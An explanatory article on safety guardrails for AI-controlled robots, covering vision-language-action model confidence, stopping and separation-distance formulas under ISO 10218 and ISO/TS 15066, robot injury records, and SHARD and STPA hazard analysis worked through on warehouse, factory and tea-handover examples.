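# Safety guardrails for AI-controlled robots

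## What a robot guardrail is and how its layers fit together

A robot guardrail is a safety layer that checks, corrects or stops a robot's actions and is separate from the controller that does the task. It may be a program, an electrical circuit or both. For decades, most industrial robots repeated movements programmed by an engineer, who could list the dangers in advance. Many newer robots run on large neural networks, take instructions in ordinary language and work in places that change from hour to hour, such as homes and busy warehouses. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these robots need new guardrails because classical robot safety assumes limits that can be fixed in advance, while the hazards in open surroundings depend on context.

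The word "guardrail" also covers chatbot filters, which look for harmful language. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that such filters do not check whether a movement respects the physical limits set by the robot's joints, its motors and the objects around it. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement.

### Sense, plan, move

A robot runs in a loop. Cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors measure the robot's surroundings and posture. Software uses these measurements to estimate what is where, a planner picks the next step, and a low-level controller converts that step into motor commands. Then the sensors measure again. Feng and colleagues note that the physics of the robot's motion can amplify an error from any stage before a later pass through the loop corrects it.

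The policy is the program that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. Most recent policies are neural networks that developers train to reproduce the movements in many recorded demonstrations of a task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network of this kind that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs only numbers, which represent robot movements. The model card in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists the output as "continuous numerical values that represent robot actions". OpenVLA, an open-source model widely used by researchers, produces seven values per step, one for each dimension of the arm's motion.

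Some systems divide the work between two models. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes, alongside vision-language-action models (VLAs). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe how the reasoning model hands its plan to a lower-level VLA, which executes the movements. A guardrail can therefore inspect the plan as well as the motor commands.

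Timing complicates this because many VLAs output a whole chunk of movements from a single observation, and the scene may change before the robot finishes them. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) aims to reduce this problem. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists time pressure, errors that build up over a long movement, and irreversible harm among the things that distinguish VLA safety from chatbot safety.

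### Why a confident output is no evidence of a safe movement

OpenVLA and similar models choose each output value from a fixed list and assign a probability to every option. An engineer could treat a high probability as a sign that all is well only if the probabilities were calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines calibration to mean, for example, that a robot succeeds in 80 percent of the attempts for which it reports 80 percent confidence. But each probability applies to the next small movement, while safety and success depend on the outcome of the whole sequence. In simulated runs of OpenVLA, the confidence gap between successful and failed attempts was generally widest about halfway through and closed again near the end. Zollo and Zemel's explanation is that a policy can still assign high probability to its next action after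 the task has failed beyond recovery.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how well OpenVLA's confidence separates failures from successes across 100 simulated task set-ups, of which the model completed 58. In a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the lower confidence only about 45 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. This is because imitation training teaches a network to match the demonstrated movement and gives it no information about whether its own attempts succeed. The test covered one model in one simulator, so the exact figure may not carry over to other robots, but the result is still a good reason not to use raw confidence as a safety signal.

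Smooth movement is not a reliable sign of safety either. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) studies policies that turn random noise into movements, a common design in recent vision-language-action models (VLAs). Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right, and the policy has learned both routes. Some noise values then produce a left turn and others a right turn. As the noise changes gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value, the output also changes gradually, so some values in between must produce a path into the island. The probability of drawing one of these values is above zero, so the policy will eventually do so.

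The proof holds even if the policy has perfect information about the scene, and more training data does not remove the problem. The collision rate can still be very small. A designer can avoid the problem by letting the policy drop one of the routes or by adding a separate left-or-right choice before the smooth part begins. Soh and Lim call an output that breaks physical limits in this way an action hallucination.

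*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by Or (2026), introduces a broader term, the silent failure. It means that a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world, while no program crashes and no alarm sounds. Formally, a silent failure occurs whenever the system allows an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world, or allows one without enough evidence that it is safe. A robot that drives through an aisle it cannot see has therefore failed even if it hits nothing. This definition is sensible because the same behaviour could injure someone another time.

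This section takes several of its terms from that review by Or, the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in the field. Or argues there for an independent layer that authorizes each action, and reports no experiments. The review's definitions and arithmetic don't depend on any, but its claim that robots lack such a layer is an interested party's reading of the literature.

### A half-hidden person in a warehouse aisle

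Picture a mobile robot driving down a warehouse aisle toward a pallet at 1.2 metres per second. A stack of boxes hides part of a person who may step out. (In Or's version of the example the hidden object is a pallet; the numbers are the same.) Before the guardrail lets the robot continue, it needs the distance in which the robot can stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, t the delay between a change in the scene and the start of braking, and a the deceleration the brakes can deliver. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the robot covers 0.30 m before it starts braking. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 m, and a safety margin of 0.20 m brings the total to 0.95 m. If only 0.8 m of floor is reliably clear, the robot doesn't have enough room to stop with that margin, even if the planned route is sensible and the policy assigns it high confidence.

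The robot might still stop in time, since delay and braking together use 0.75 m, which leaves 5 cm. But at 1.2 m/s the robot travels 5 cm in about 42 milliseconds, so one late sensor reading would use up that margin. The formula also treats the obstacle as stationary. This robot takes a second to stop, and a person walking toward it at 1 m/s would cover a metre in that time.

To judge distance reliably, Or's check subtracts the uncertainty of the distance estimate before comparing it with the required distance. If the sensors put the nearest obstacle at 1.1 m and could be wrong by 0.3 m, the check uses 0.8 m, which fails the test even though the raw estimate would pass.

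Three fields of engineering contribute to a check like this one. One of them, protective control, limits how fast the robot may go, how hard it may push, and how close it may come. Its central idea is the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid harm given its brakes and motors. At 1.2 m/s with 0.8 m of clear floor, the warehouse robot is outside that set once the safety margin is included. Control engineers have exact tools, such as control barrier functions, for computing commands that keep a machine inside the set. These tools all depend on the distance they receive being accurate. If an old map shows an empty aisle when a person is in it, the robot can hit that person even though the calculation was done correctly.

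Safety analysis happens before the robot drives. In a hazard analysis, engineers search systematically for hazards, meaning states of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and for the ways each could arise. For the aisle, they might note that a person can step out from behind stacked goods and that the robot's map can be out of date. Each entry then becomes a safety constraint, a condition that a machine can check. For example, the stopping distance must never exceed the stretch of floor that is reliably clear, or the robot must slow down at every blind corner. Feng and colleagues trace this practice to functional safety, the older discipline of preventing harm from hardware faults and software errors. The weakness of hazard analysis is that engineers can't write constraints for hazards they haven't thought of.

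AI reliability techniques address the chance that a model is wrong. They include tests for stale or faulty sensor data, estimates of a model's uncertainty, and detectors for distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training conditions and its current ones. For example, a person crouching behind boxes may not resemble anything in the training images. If a detector flags the scene as unfamiliar, the guardrail can widen its uncertainty estimate and count a shorter stretch of floor as clear. The warning alone does not determine what the robot should do next, so the three fields depend on one another. The analysis supplies the rule, the reliability techniques show how far to trust the measurements, and protective control uses both to set the robot's speed.

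### Three places to act

A guardrail can check the plan before any movement starts. Kim and colleagues call this a decision gate. It catches mistakes of meaning, such as a plan to set a soft toy on a hot stove, which no speed limit would catch. But it is slow, particularly if it relies on a large model, and it can detect little in the aisle because the instruction "Move to the target pallet" is harmless.

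A guardrail can also check motor commands, which is where Kim and colleagues put an action gate. The gate checks each command against physical limits and can replace an unsafe command with a nearby safe one. A guardrail that does this is called a safety filter. It works fast enough to respond when a person steps out after the plan has passed its check. But it has no information about what an action means, so a filter that prevents collisions doesn't account for the extra care needed to hand someone a knife rather than a spoon. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists both RoboGuard, which checks plans written by a language model, and CORE, which filters the controller's output.

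The last layer is an independent stop. For example, a laser scanner with its own circuit to the brakes can halt the robot when anything enters a fixed zone, whatever the AI software outputs. Engineers call this automatic halt a protective stop. They call the function behind it a safety function because its failure would directly raise the risk of injury. Standards grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. In the four-layer scheme of Feng and colleagues, the physical layer of sensors and actuators is the final defence against harm. A stop at this level is crude because it cannot distinguish a person from a cardboard box, but it still works when the planner, the map and the policy are all wrong.

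Guardrails in the three places differ in how much they cover and how strongly they enforce it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement over a narrow scope. The paper's deployments involve conversation and therapy, not moving machinery, but the trade-off fits the aisle well. A plan check can test for almost anything but can't physically stop the robot, while a scanner on the brake circuit stops the robot whenever it works but detects only one thing.

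Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If the planner, the plan check and the motor filter all read the same outdated map, one error defeats all three. Kim and colleagues therefore want a guardrail to share neither parameters nor training objectives with the model it checks. They concede that this is hard to guarantee when the guardrail is also a large AI model, because models from different companies often learn from overlapping data. Their position paper argues for the design but doesn't test it.

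### Five possible decisions

Wherever it sits, a guardrail has more options than yes and no. Or's review names five, which the table applies to the aisle.

| Decision | Effect on the command | In the warehouse aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It passes unchanged | Fresh sensor data show 3 m of clear floor |
| Modify | A safer command replaces it | The robot slows to 1.0 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance to 0.76 m |
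| Block | It never reaches the motors | The robot is standing still, and the policy proposes to set off at 1.2 m/s into the 0.8 m gap |
| Fall back | A prepared safe behaviour takes over | The robot is already moving at 1.2 m/s when the gap shrinks, so it brakes to a halt |
| Ask a person | It waits for a human answer | The robot has stopped, and its sensors still cannot settle what is behind the boxes |

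Blocking a command does not slow a robot that is already moving, so the robot also needs a fallback, an action to take in place of the blocked one. The fallback needs its own safety check, because stopping is a good choice in an empty aisle but a poor one in front of a forklift. Modified commands need repeated adjustment because the clear floor ahead gets shorter as the robot moves forward. With 0.5 m left, it may travel at no more than about 0.65 m/s.

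### Missed hazards and needless stops

Every guardrail makes two kinds of error: missed hazards, where it lets an unsafe action through, and needless stops, where it halts the robot or refuses an action when there was no danger. Never letting the robot move would eliminate missed hazards, and removing the guardrail would eliminate needless stops, so either error rate means little without the other.

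If the margin in the stopping formula is raised from 0.2 m to 0.5 m, the robot needs 1.25 m of clear floor. It will then stop for more people who really were about to step out, but it will also stop for many more boxes.

Because most actions are safe, even a low rate of needless stops adds up. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 movements in a shift and 10 of them are dangerous. A guardrail that catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the safe ones will stop the robot about 109 times, about 100 of them needlessly. If three such checks run in a row and err independently, together they will refuse nearly 3 percent of the safe movements. Kim and colleagues warn about this stacking of caution, in which each layer applies its strictest test regardless of the others.

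Or's review measures how often a guardrail intervenes on invalid actions, how often it interrupts valid ones, and how many of its interventions arrive before the robot is committed to the movement. For the person in the aisle, a correct block that comes too late has the same effect as a missed hazard.

Needless stops can be dangerous too. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-movement, leaving it holding the pan as the child approaches. They propose that the guardrail instead widen the required clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, slow the arm and redirect the pan to a spot farther away. It would refuse the movement only if the robot could not keep that distance.

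## Keeping robot arms a safe distance from people

Factories traditionally keep robot arms behind a fence. Opening the gate stops the arm, which works well as long as nobody needs to stand near the robot while it moves. But in some jobs a worker loads parts by hand every minute, or holds one end of a piece while the arm works on the other. For these jobs engineers build cells without a fence, where sensors and speed limits protect the worker. The guardrail in such a cell contains no AI, and an engineer can measure or look up every quantity it uses, so it is a good standard for judging guardrails that rely on learned models.

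### From the scanner to the brakes

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two cells of this kind in working factories. A horizontally mounted laser scanner watches two fields around the robot. The robot slows down when a person enters the outer warning field and stops when the person reaches the inner protective field. The permitted speed falls linearly between the two boundaries. For example, if the protective field extends to 1.2 m and the warning field to 2.2 m, the robot may move at up to half speed when a person is at 1.7 m. More elaborate rules exist, but a safety assessor can easily follow this one. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a coarser version with three zones: full speed, reduced speed and stop.

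A safety controller, separate from the one that plans the arm's movements, reads the scanner and triggers the slowdown or stop. It usually has duplicated circuits that check each other. In a function called monitored speed, it compares the arm's measured speed with the current limit and triggers a protective stop if the arm exceeds it. A related function, monitored standstill, leaves the motors powered while a person is close but triggers a stop if the arm starts to move. This safety system works the same way whether the motion commands come from a VLA or a fixed program.

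### What ISO 10218 took over in 2025

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a working cell. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to share a space: the robot stops while the person is near, the person guides the arm by hand, the robot keeps its distance, or the robot limits its force. It gave few details on how to do any of them, and the supplementary technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added them in 2016.

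*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause and traces where the contents of the specification went. The formula for the separation distance is now in a binding annex of Part 2. The force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body are unchanged, but they and the method for measuring contact forces are now in an annex that is only informative. Integrators still can't ignore them, because the binding text refers to the limits and requires measurements of force and pressure.

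Part 1 also sets how reliable safety functions must be, using performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest. Most industrial robots need level d. Level b is enough for a new category of small machines whose arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s.

The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which covers the tool, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. The change matters because the same arm is far more dangerous with a blade than with a foam gripper. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the edition does not cover consumer robots, service robots that deal with the public, or the mounting of robots on mobile platforms, so humanoids need other standards.

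### The separation distance, term by term

The warehouse robot's stopping distance treated the obstacle as stationary. A fence-free arm also has to allow for a person who keeps walking toward it until it has stopped. ISO/TS 15066 therefore adds up the following terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* lists in the specification's own notation. Written out for constant speeds, the sum is:

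S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the reaction time, from the person crossing the boundary to the start of braking, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. S_s is the distance the robot travels while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it. Z combines the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

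In one example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the standards' default when no sensor measures walking speed, and an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (reaction + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 m/s × reaction | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
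| Robot's braking distance | Fixed for this arm and speed | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | Fixed for this sensor | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors | Fixed for this set-up | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Separation distance** | | **1.19 m** | **1.71 m** |

The person's movement accounts for the largest part of the required separation distance. It is also why slow perception increases that distance so much. The person and the arm both keep moving at full speed during the reaction time, so every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm.

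In a conventional cell, the reaction time is the sum of the scanner's response time, one cycle of the safety controller and the time the brakes take to engage. A camera with a neural network takes longer. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) tested several networks that locate people in camera images. The delay has four parts: taking the image, running the network, calculating the person's position in space and slowing the robot. The worst case occurs when a person appears just after the camera has taken an image. The system has to finish processing that image before it starts on the one that shows the person, so most of the steps run twice.

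Unlike a scanner, a neural network analyzing camera images can distinguish people from objects and even hands from heads, which would prevent many needless stops. In a screwdriving task, Bricher and Müller reached cycle times up to 15 percent shorter than with conventional safety technology. But they estimated each network's maximum delay from 300-second runs on one graphics card. Such runs are too short to reveal rare delays, and a safety function has to allow for the worst case, including hardware faults. They present the system as a feasibility study, not as something ready to install in a factory.

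At the other extreme, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a safe distance of only 0.236 m for the UR10e, a widely used arm. The calculation uses a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and leaves out the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. Adding the allowances from the table would raise the result to about 0.54 m. The example also combines a top speed of 5 m/s with a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 25 cm, so the three values can't all apply at once and the true safe distance is larger still.

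The formula's weak point is the assumed walking speed. In the 0.4 s used in the table, someone running toward the arm at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m, while a walker covers 0.64 m. The intrusion and error allowances are too small to make up the 0.56 m difference.

### Choosing between a large field and a slow robot

Slowing down is often better than stopping. If the arm in the table runs at 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in half the time and a quarter of the distance. The required separation falls from 1.19 m to 0.79 m, so the robot can keep working with a person standing a metre away.

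An integrator therefore has to choose between a large protective field and a small one. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people who don't work at the cell keep walking through the field's edge, and each of them causes a stop and a restart. A small field causes few stops but forces the robot to move slowly or to brake harder than its gears and load may tolerate. Bajrami and colleagues calculated this trade-off. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software replayed those paths against each candidate field and counted the stops it would have caused. The best field loses the least working time to stops and slow movement combined.

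In one cell, the proposed change would reduce the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across both cells, but two cells are a small sample, and confidentiality agreements keep most of the data unpublished. The method's design matters more here than the size of the gain, because the camera and its neural network are used only to suggest changes. The calculation gives each candidate field a speed that satisfies the distance formula, and a safety engineer reviews the proposal before anyone changes the cell. If the camera system is wrong about where people walk, the factory loses time, but the scanner still stops the robot.

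Even so, Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond the first two companies. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

### Limiting speed and force so that contact does not injure

The distance formula requires a gap between the person and the arm even when the arm is barely moving. The person still covers 0.16 m during the reaction time, and the two allowances add 0.30 m. The total of 0.46 m is too far for someone to pass a part from hand to gripper. For such work the standard offers the other method, power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force below a limit for each part of the body, based on pain thresholds.

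The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot hits a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body part against something, such as a table edge.

For a transient contact, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot and the body part, and the spring is the soft tissue. In the worst case the entire energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring:

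½·μ·v² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μ·k)

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and v is the highest permitted relative speed. μ combines the effective masses of the body part (m_H) and the robot (m_R) according to 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts.

For the hand and fingers, ISO/TS 15066 gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. The permitted force is 140 N for clamping and twice that, 280 N, for a brief impact. Suppose the arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg and it carries 2 kg, so that m_R is 12 kg. Then μ is 0.57 kg, and the speed limit is

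v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

That is fast for a robot arm, and the arm's weight hardly affects the limit. Doubling m_R to 24 kg lowers it only to 1.34 m/s, because the arm pushes a light, free hand out of the way. But the limit applies to the relative speed of the arm and hand, so the arm has to move more slowly when the hand is moving toward it.

A clamped hand cannot move away, so it has to absorb the energy of the whole arm. The force limit also drops to 140 N. Putting 140 N and the full 12 kg into the same equation gives a speed of about 0.15 m/s. This estimate is rough because the model describes free impacts and ignores the motors' continued push. But it explains why integrators look for places where a hand could get caught between the arm and a fixture, and why the 2025 edition requires measurements instead of relying on calculation. It also explains why Hartmann and colleagues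 judge that keeping a distance will often remain the better choice for faster work.

The two methods also work together. In Bricher and Müller's system, the robot runs fast while people are far away. When someone comes within the separation distance, the robot keeps working but slows to a speed at which contact would stay within the limits.

### What the injury records show

Most recorded US deaths involving robots happened during maintenance, a situation neither calculation describes. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the 41 happened during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of those 24, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor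 or troubleshooting.

These workers had to get close to the machine, but the guard was there to keep people away from it. The accepted protection for such work is lockout, in which the worker switches off the power and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. In 1984 a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without locking out the power, and the robot killed him. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) presents the case as the first publicly documented death of its kind in the United States, although Layne dates the first death to 1979. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* adds that the robot trapped the man against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years of experience in die casting and had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier, so unfamiliarity with the machine does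 little to explain his death.

Layne describes other, similar deaths. One worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again. Another died after something unintentionally tripped a light sensor and set a robotic platform in motion. In each case the robot was standing still but still had power, and the worker could easily have assumed it was safe. A barrier can add to the danger. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has described a robot that completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

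Nonfatal injuries follow a different pattern. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, the largest collection so far. About 85 percent involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58 percent of the injuries. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, caused 21 percent, and slips, trips and falls caused 11 percent. In 202 cases the robot had no power, so a scanner or speed limit would not have prevented most of them.

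The number of claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, since robots became more common worldwide during that time, but the study has no figures for the number of robots in Ohio or the hours people spent near them. Robots with and without cages can't be compared either, because nobody knows how many of each kind were in use. The claims mention an uncaged robot 336 times and a caged one 150 times, but more than half don't specify.

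Sanders and colleagues analysed 77 severe-injury incidents that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, they call for guards that detect individual limbs and for measures against finger amputations. A horizontal scanner is poorly suited to this because it detects only what crosses its plane, typically legs, and the intrusion allowance has to account for an arm that reaches over it.

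### What the safeguards cannot detect

A scanner measures where something is and a speed monitor measures how fast the arm moves, but neither detects what the gripper holds. OSHA's technical manual warns that even small robots with a payload of 3 kg can have very dangerous uses.

The contact model fails first for sharp objects. A force of 280 N spread over 4 square centimetres of padded surface produces a pressure of 70 N/cm². The same force on a blade edge of 2 square millimetres produces 14,000 N/cm², so the limit of 1.35 m/s does not make an arm that carries a knife safe. The standard therefore also limits pressure and calls for integrators to round edges and enlarge contact surfaces. Integrators can do this for the robot's own parts but not for a workpiece that has to be sharp.

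The model does not work for heat, because a hot casting burns skin at almost no force. The Ohio claims include 36 burns, though the study does not report how many came from something the robot was holding. ISO (2025) lists molten metals and acids among the uses that Part 2 of the standard does not cover.

Keeping a distance protects better against a hot or sharp load, if the integrator measures from the load, not the gripper. A pipe that sticks out 40 cm past the gripper reduces the separation by 40 cm. The formula also assumes that the danger ends when the robot stops, but a part that slips out of a failing gripper or a fragment of a broken grinding wheel keeps flying. The OSHA manual lists both as causes of injury.

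In a conventional cell, the integrator can deal with all of this in advance because the risk assessment covers one gripper, a known set of parts and a fixed program. The 2025 edition adds a list of hazards specific to grippers and tools, according to Hartmann and colleagues. An arm that follows spoken instructions may pick up a sponge and then a pair of scissors. The scanner, safety controller and speed monitor will still apply the limits calculated for the sponge when the arm is holding the scissors.

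## Turning a hazard analysis into rules a robot can enforce

The designers of a home robot can't list in advance everything it will pick up, so they have to search more widely than an integrator would for what could go wrong. They then have to write the results as rules that a program can check. ISO 10218-1, the main robot standard, gives little help with the search. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its 2025 edition replaces six paragraphs of guidance on risk assessment with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery.

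### How one sorting task led to 22 safety policies

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012), from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, covers the whole process from searching for hazards to enforcing safety rules. It describes the design of a safety layer for a wheeled robot that collects parts, inspects them and puts them on one of two conveyors. In a second version, a person hands the part to the robot.

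The team first broke the task into small steps, such as "pick up part". They then used elements of SHARD, a method for software-based systems, to search for hazards. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Applying them to "pick up part", an engineer would consider a gripper that never closes, closes on nothing, closes too early or too late, or squeezes too hard.

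Guide words help find deviations from the planned task, but they are less useful for events unrelated to it. The team therefore added a checklist, compiled by imagining a robot at work in a factory, a restaurant and a home. It includes rugs that make the wheels slip, glass walkways, curtains, children who climb on the robot and deaf people who can't hear its spoken instructions.

The team gave each hazard a risk class based on its severity and expected frequency, and hazards in the two worst classes needed a safety requirement. If software could meet the requirement, the team wrote it as a safety policy, a rule that compares sensor readings and the robot's state with fixed limits, then allows, slows or stops particular motors. The team wrote 22 policies for the sorting task. Three abort the task, 14 stop some or all of the motors, and five slow the robot down. Seven of the 22 came from the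 checklist, including the ones for fire, a wet floor and an unexpected change in the robot's weight. The same team wrote the checklist and did the analysis, so another team might get a different share.

Many policies also have a confidence threshold that depends on the risk. One policy slows the robot when it is carrying something and a person is present. To set its threshold, the team multiplied a severity weight of 1.5 by a weight of 0.5 for direct risk to one person, then subtracted the result, 0.75, from 1. The robot therefore slows down as soon as it is 25 percent confident that it has detected someone. With a threshold this low, it often slows down needlessly but misses fewer people. The team chose the weights using its own judgement.

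### What the Bristol experiments tested

The policies run in parallel in a protection system between the robot's controllers and its motors. If one policy outputs "slow" and another outputs "stop", the robot stops.

Woodman and colleagues tested the protection system on a simulated robot by injecting faults. In one run, 72 seconds into the task, they made a controller request forward motion while the robot stood in front of a table. The system blocked the request and prevented a collision. They note that this was expected, because the policy always activates when the robot detects a table. The experiment shows that a faulty controller can't override a rule, but it doesn't show that the 22 rules are the right ones.

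In another experiment, researchers fed two false readings, 50 milliseconds apart, into a distance sensor. The system has less confidence in a sensor when its repeated readings differ more, so confidence fell below the threshold and triggered the policy. This works for a sensor that flickers, but a sensor stuck at a plausible value produces identical readings and so gets the highest possible confidence score.

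The paper also contains an example of a requirement translated incorrectly into a rule. According to the text, the robot stops if an obstacle is closer than 200 mm *or* if confidence falls below 0.7. The rule printed underneath stops the robot only if the obstacle is closer than 200 mm *and* confidence is at least 0.7, so the robot would keep driving when a reading is unreliable. The experiment's outcome matches the text, so the program probably used the correct version. Writing the rule as a permission makes this mistake easier to avoid: the robot may drive forward only if the distance is at least 200 mm and confidence is at least 0.7.

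The slowest policy, which detects people, took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the motors. The simulated robot moved at 0.15 m/s, so it travelled about 3 cm in that time. The warehouse robot from the stopping-distance example, moving at 1.2 m/s, would travel 26 cm in the same time.

### STPA, worked through for a hot drink

SHARD looks for deviations from what the system is supposed to do, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. The example below uses a robot that hands a cup of tea to someone in an armchair, with illustrative numbers.

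**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first name the unacceptable losses, in this case a person being scalded. Then they name the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss in the worst case, such as "a cup of hot liquid has no secure support". The wording deliberately leaves out the cause, because mentioning a slipping gripper would make it easy to overlook other causes.

**Control structure.** Next they draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The handover program commands the gripper. A force sensor in the wrist reports how much of the cup's weight the robot is carrying, and a camera reports where the person's hand is. The person belongs in the diagram too, because they grip and pull the cup based on what they see and feel.

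**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the command "open the gripper".

| How the command is unsafe | In the handover |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The person holds the full weight and pulls, but the gripper stays closed and the tea spills |
| Given when it causes harm | The gripper opens while nobody is holding the cup |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The gripper opens when the person touches the cup, before they carry its weight |
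| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The gripper stops half open and catches on the handle as the person lifts the cup away |

**Causes.** The analysts work out how each entry could happen. In the third row, for example, the person shifts in the chair and puts a hand under the cup to steady it. The wrist sensor correctly detects a drop in load. The program treats this as a sign that the person has taken the cup, so it opens the gripper. The person then moves their hand away, and the cup falls.

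**Constraints.** Leveson and Thomas derive constraints by inverting the unsafe control actions. The causes show which measurements the constraints need:

1. While the drink is above 50 °C, the gripper must stay closed until the person has carried at least 80 percent of the cup's weight for 0.5 seconds without interruption.
2. Once that condition is met, the gripper must open fully within 0.3 seconds.

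A full cup of 400 g weighs 3.9 newtons, so the wrist sensor has to read less than 0.8 newtons for half a second before the gripper may open. A simple program can check both constraints with a thermometer, a force sensor and a clock. But the first constraint makes spills more likely, because the longer the robot waits, the more people will tug at the cup while the gripper is still closed. A designer would have to set the waiting time by watching how people take cups, and the temperature limit from data on burns. Neither constraint helps if the person takes the full weight and then drops the cup. Reducing that risk requires a lid or cooler tea, not another software rule.

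### Harm done by parts that all work as designed

Older methods concentrate on component failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part can fail and what happens when it does. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and trace the combinations of failures that could produce it. In the tea example, engineers using these methods would find that the gripper motor can lose power and the force sensor can break. They could easily miss the accident involving a person who steadies the cup, because the sensor, the program and the gripper all do what their designers specified.

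Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs detected touchdown, but unfolding the legs also made them produce false signals. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software interpreted the false signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

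The handbook states that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook cites only workshop presentations for these comparisons, so this is an advocate's summary. STPA also does not replace failure analysis, because it looks at the worst case and does not give the failure rates engineers need to establish a performance level.

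Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used both SHARD and STPA on a robot whose two arms support patients with weak upper bodies during a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patient themselves because of the radiation. The robot has to touch the patient, so a minimum separation distance can't be used as a safeguard. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading what the robot was doing, without any part failing.

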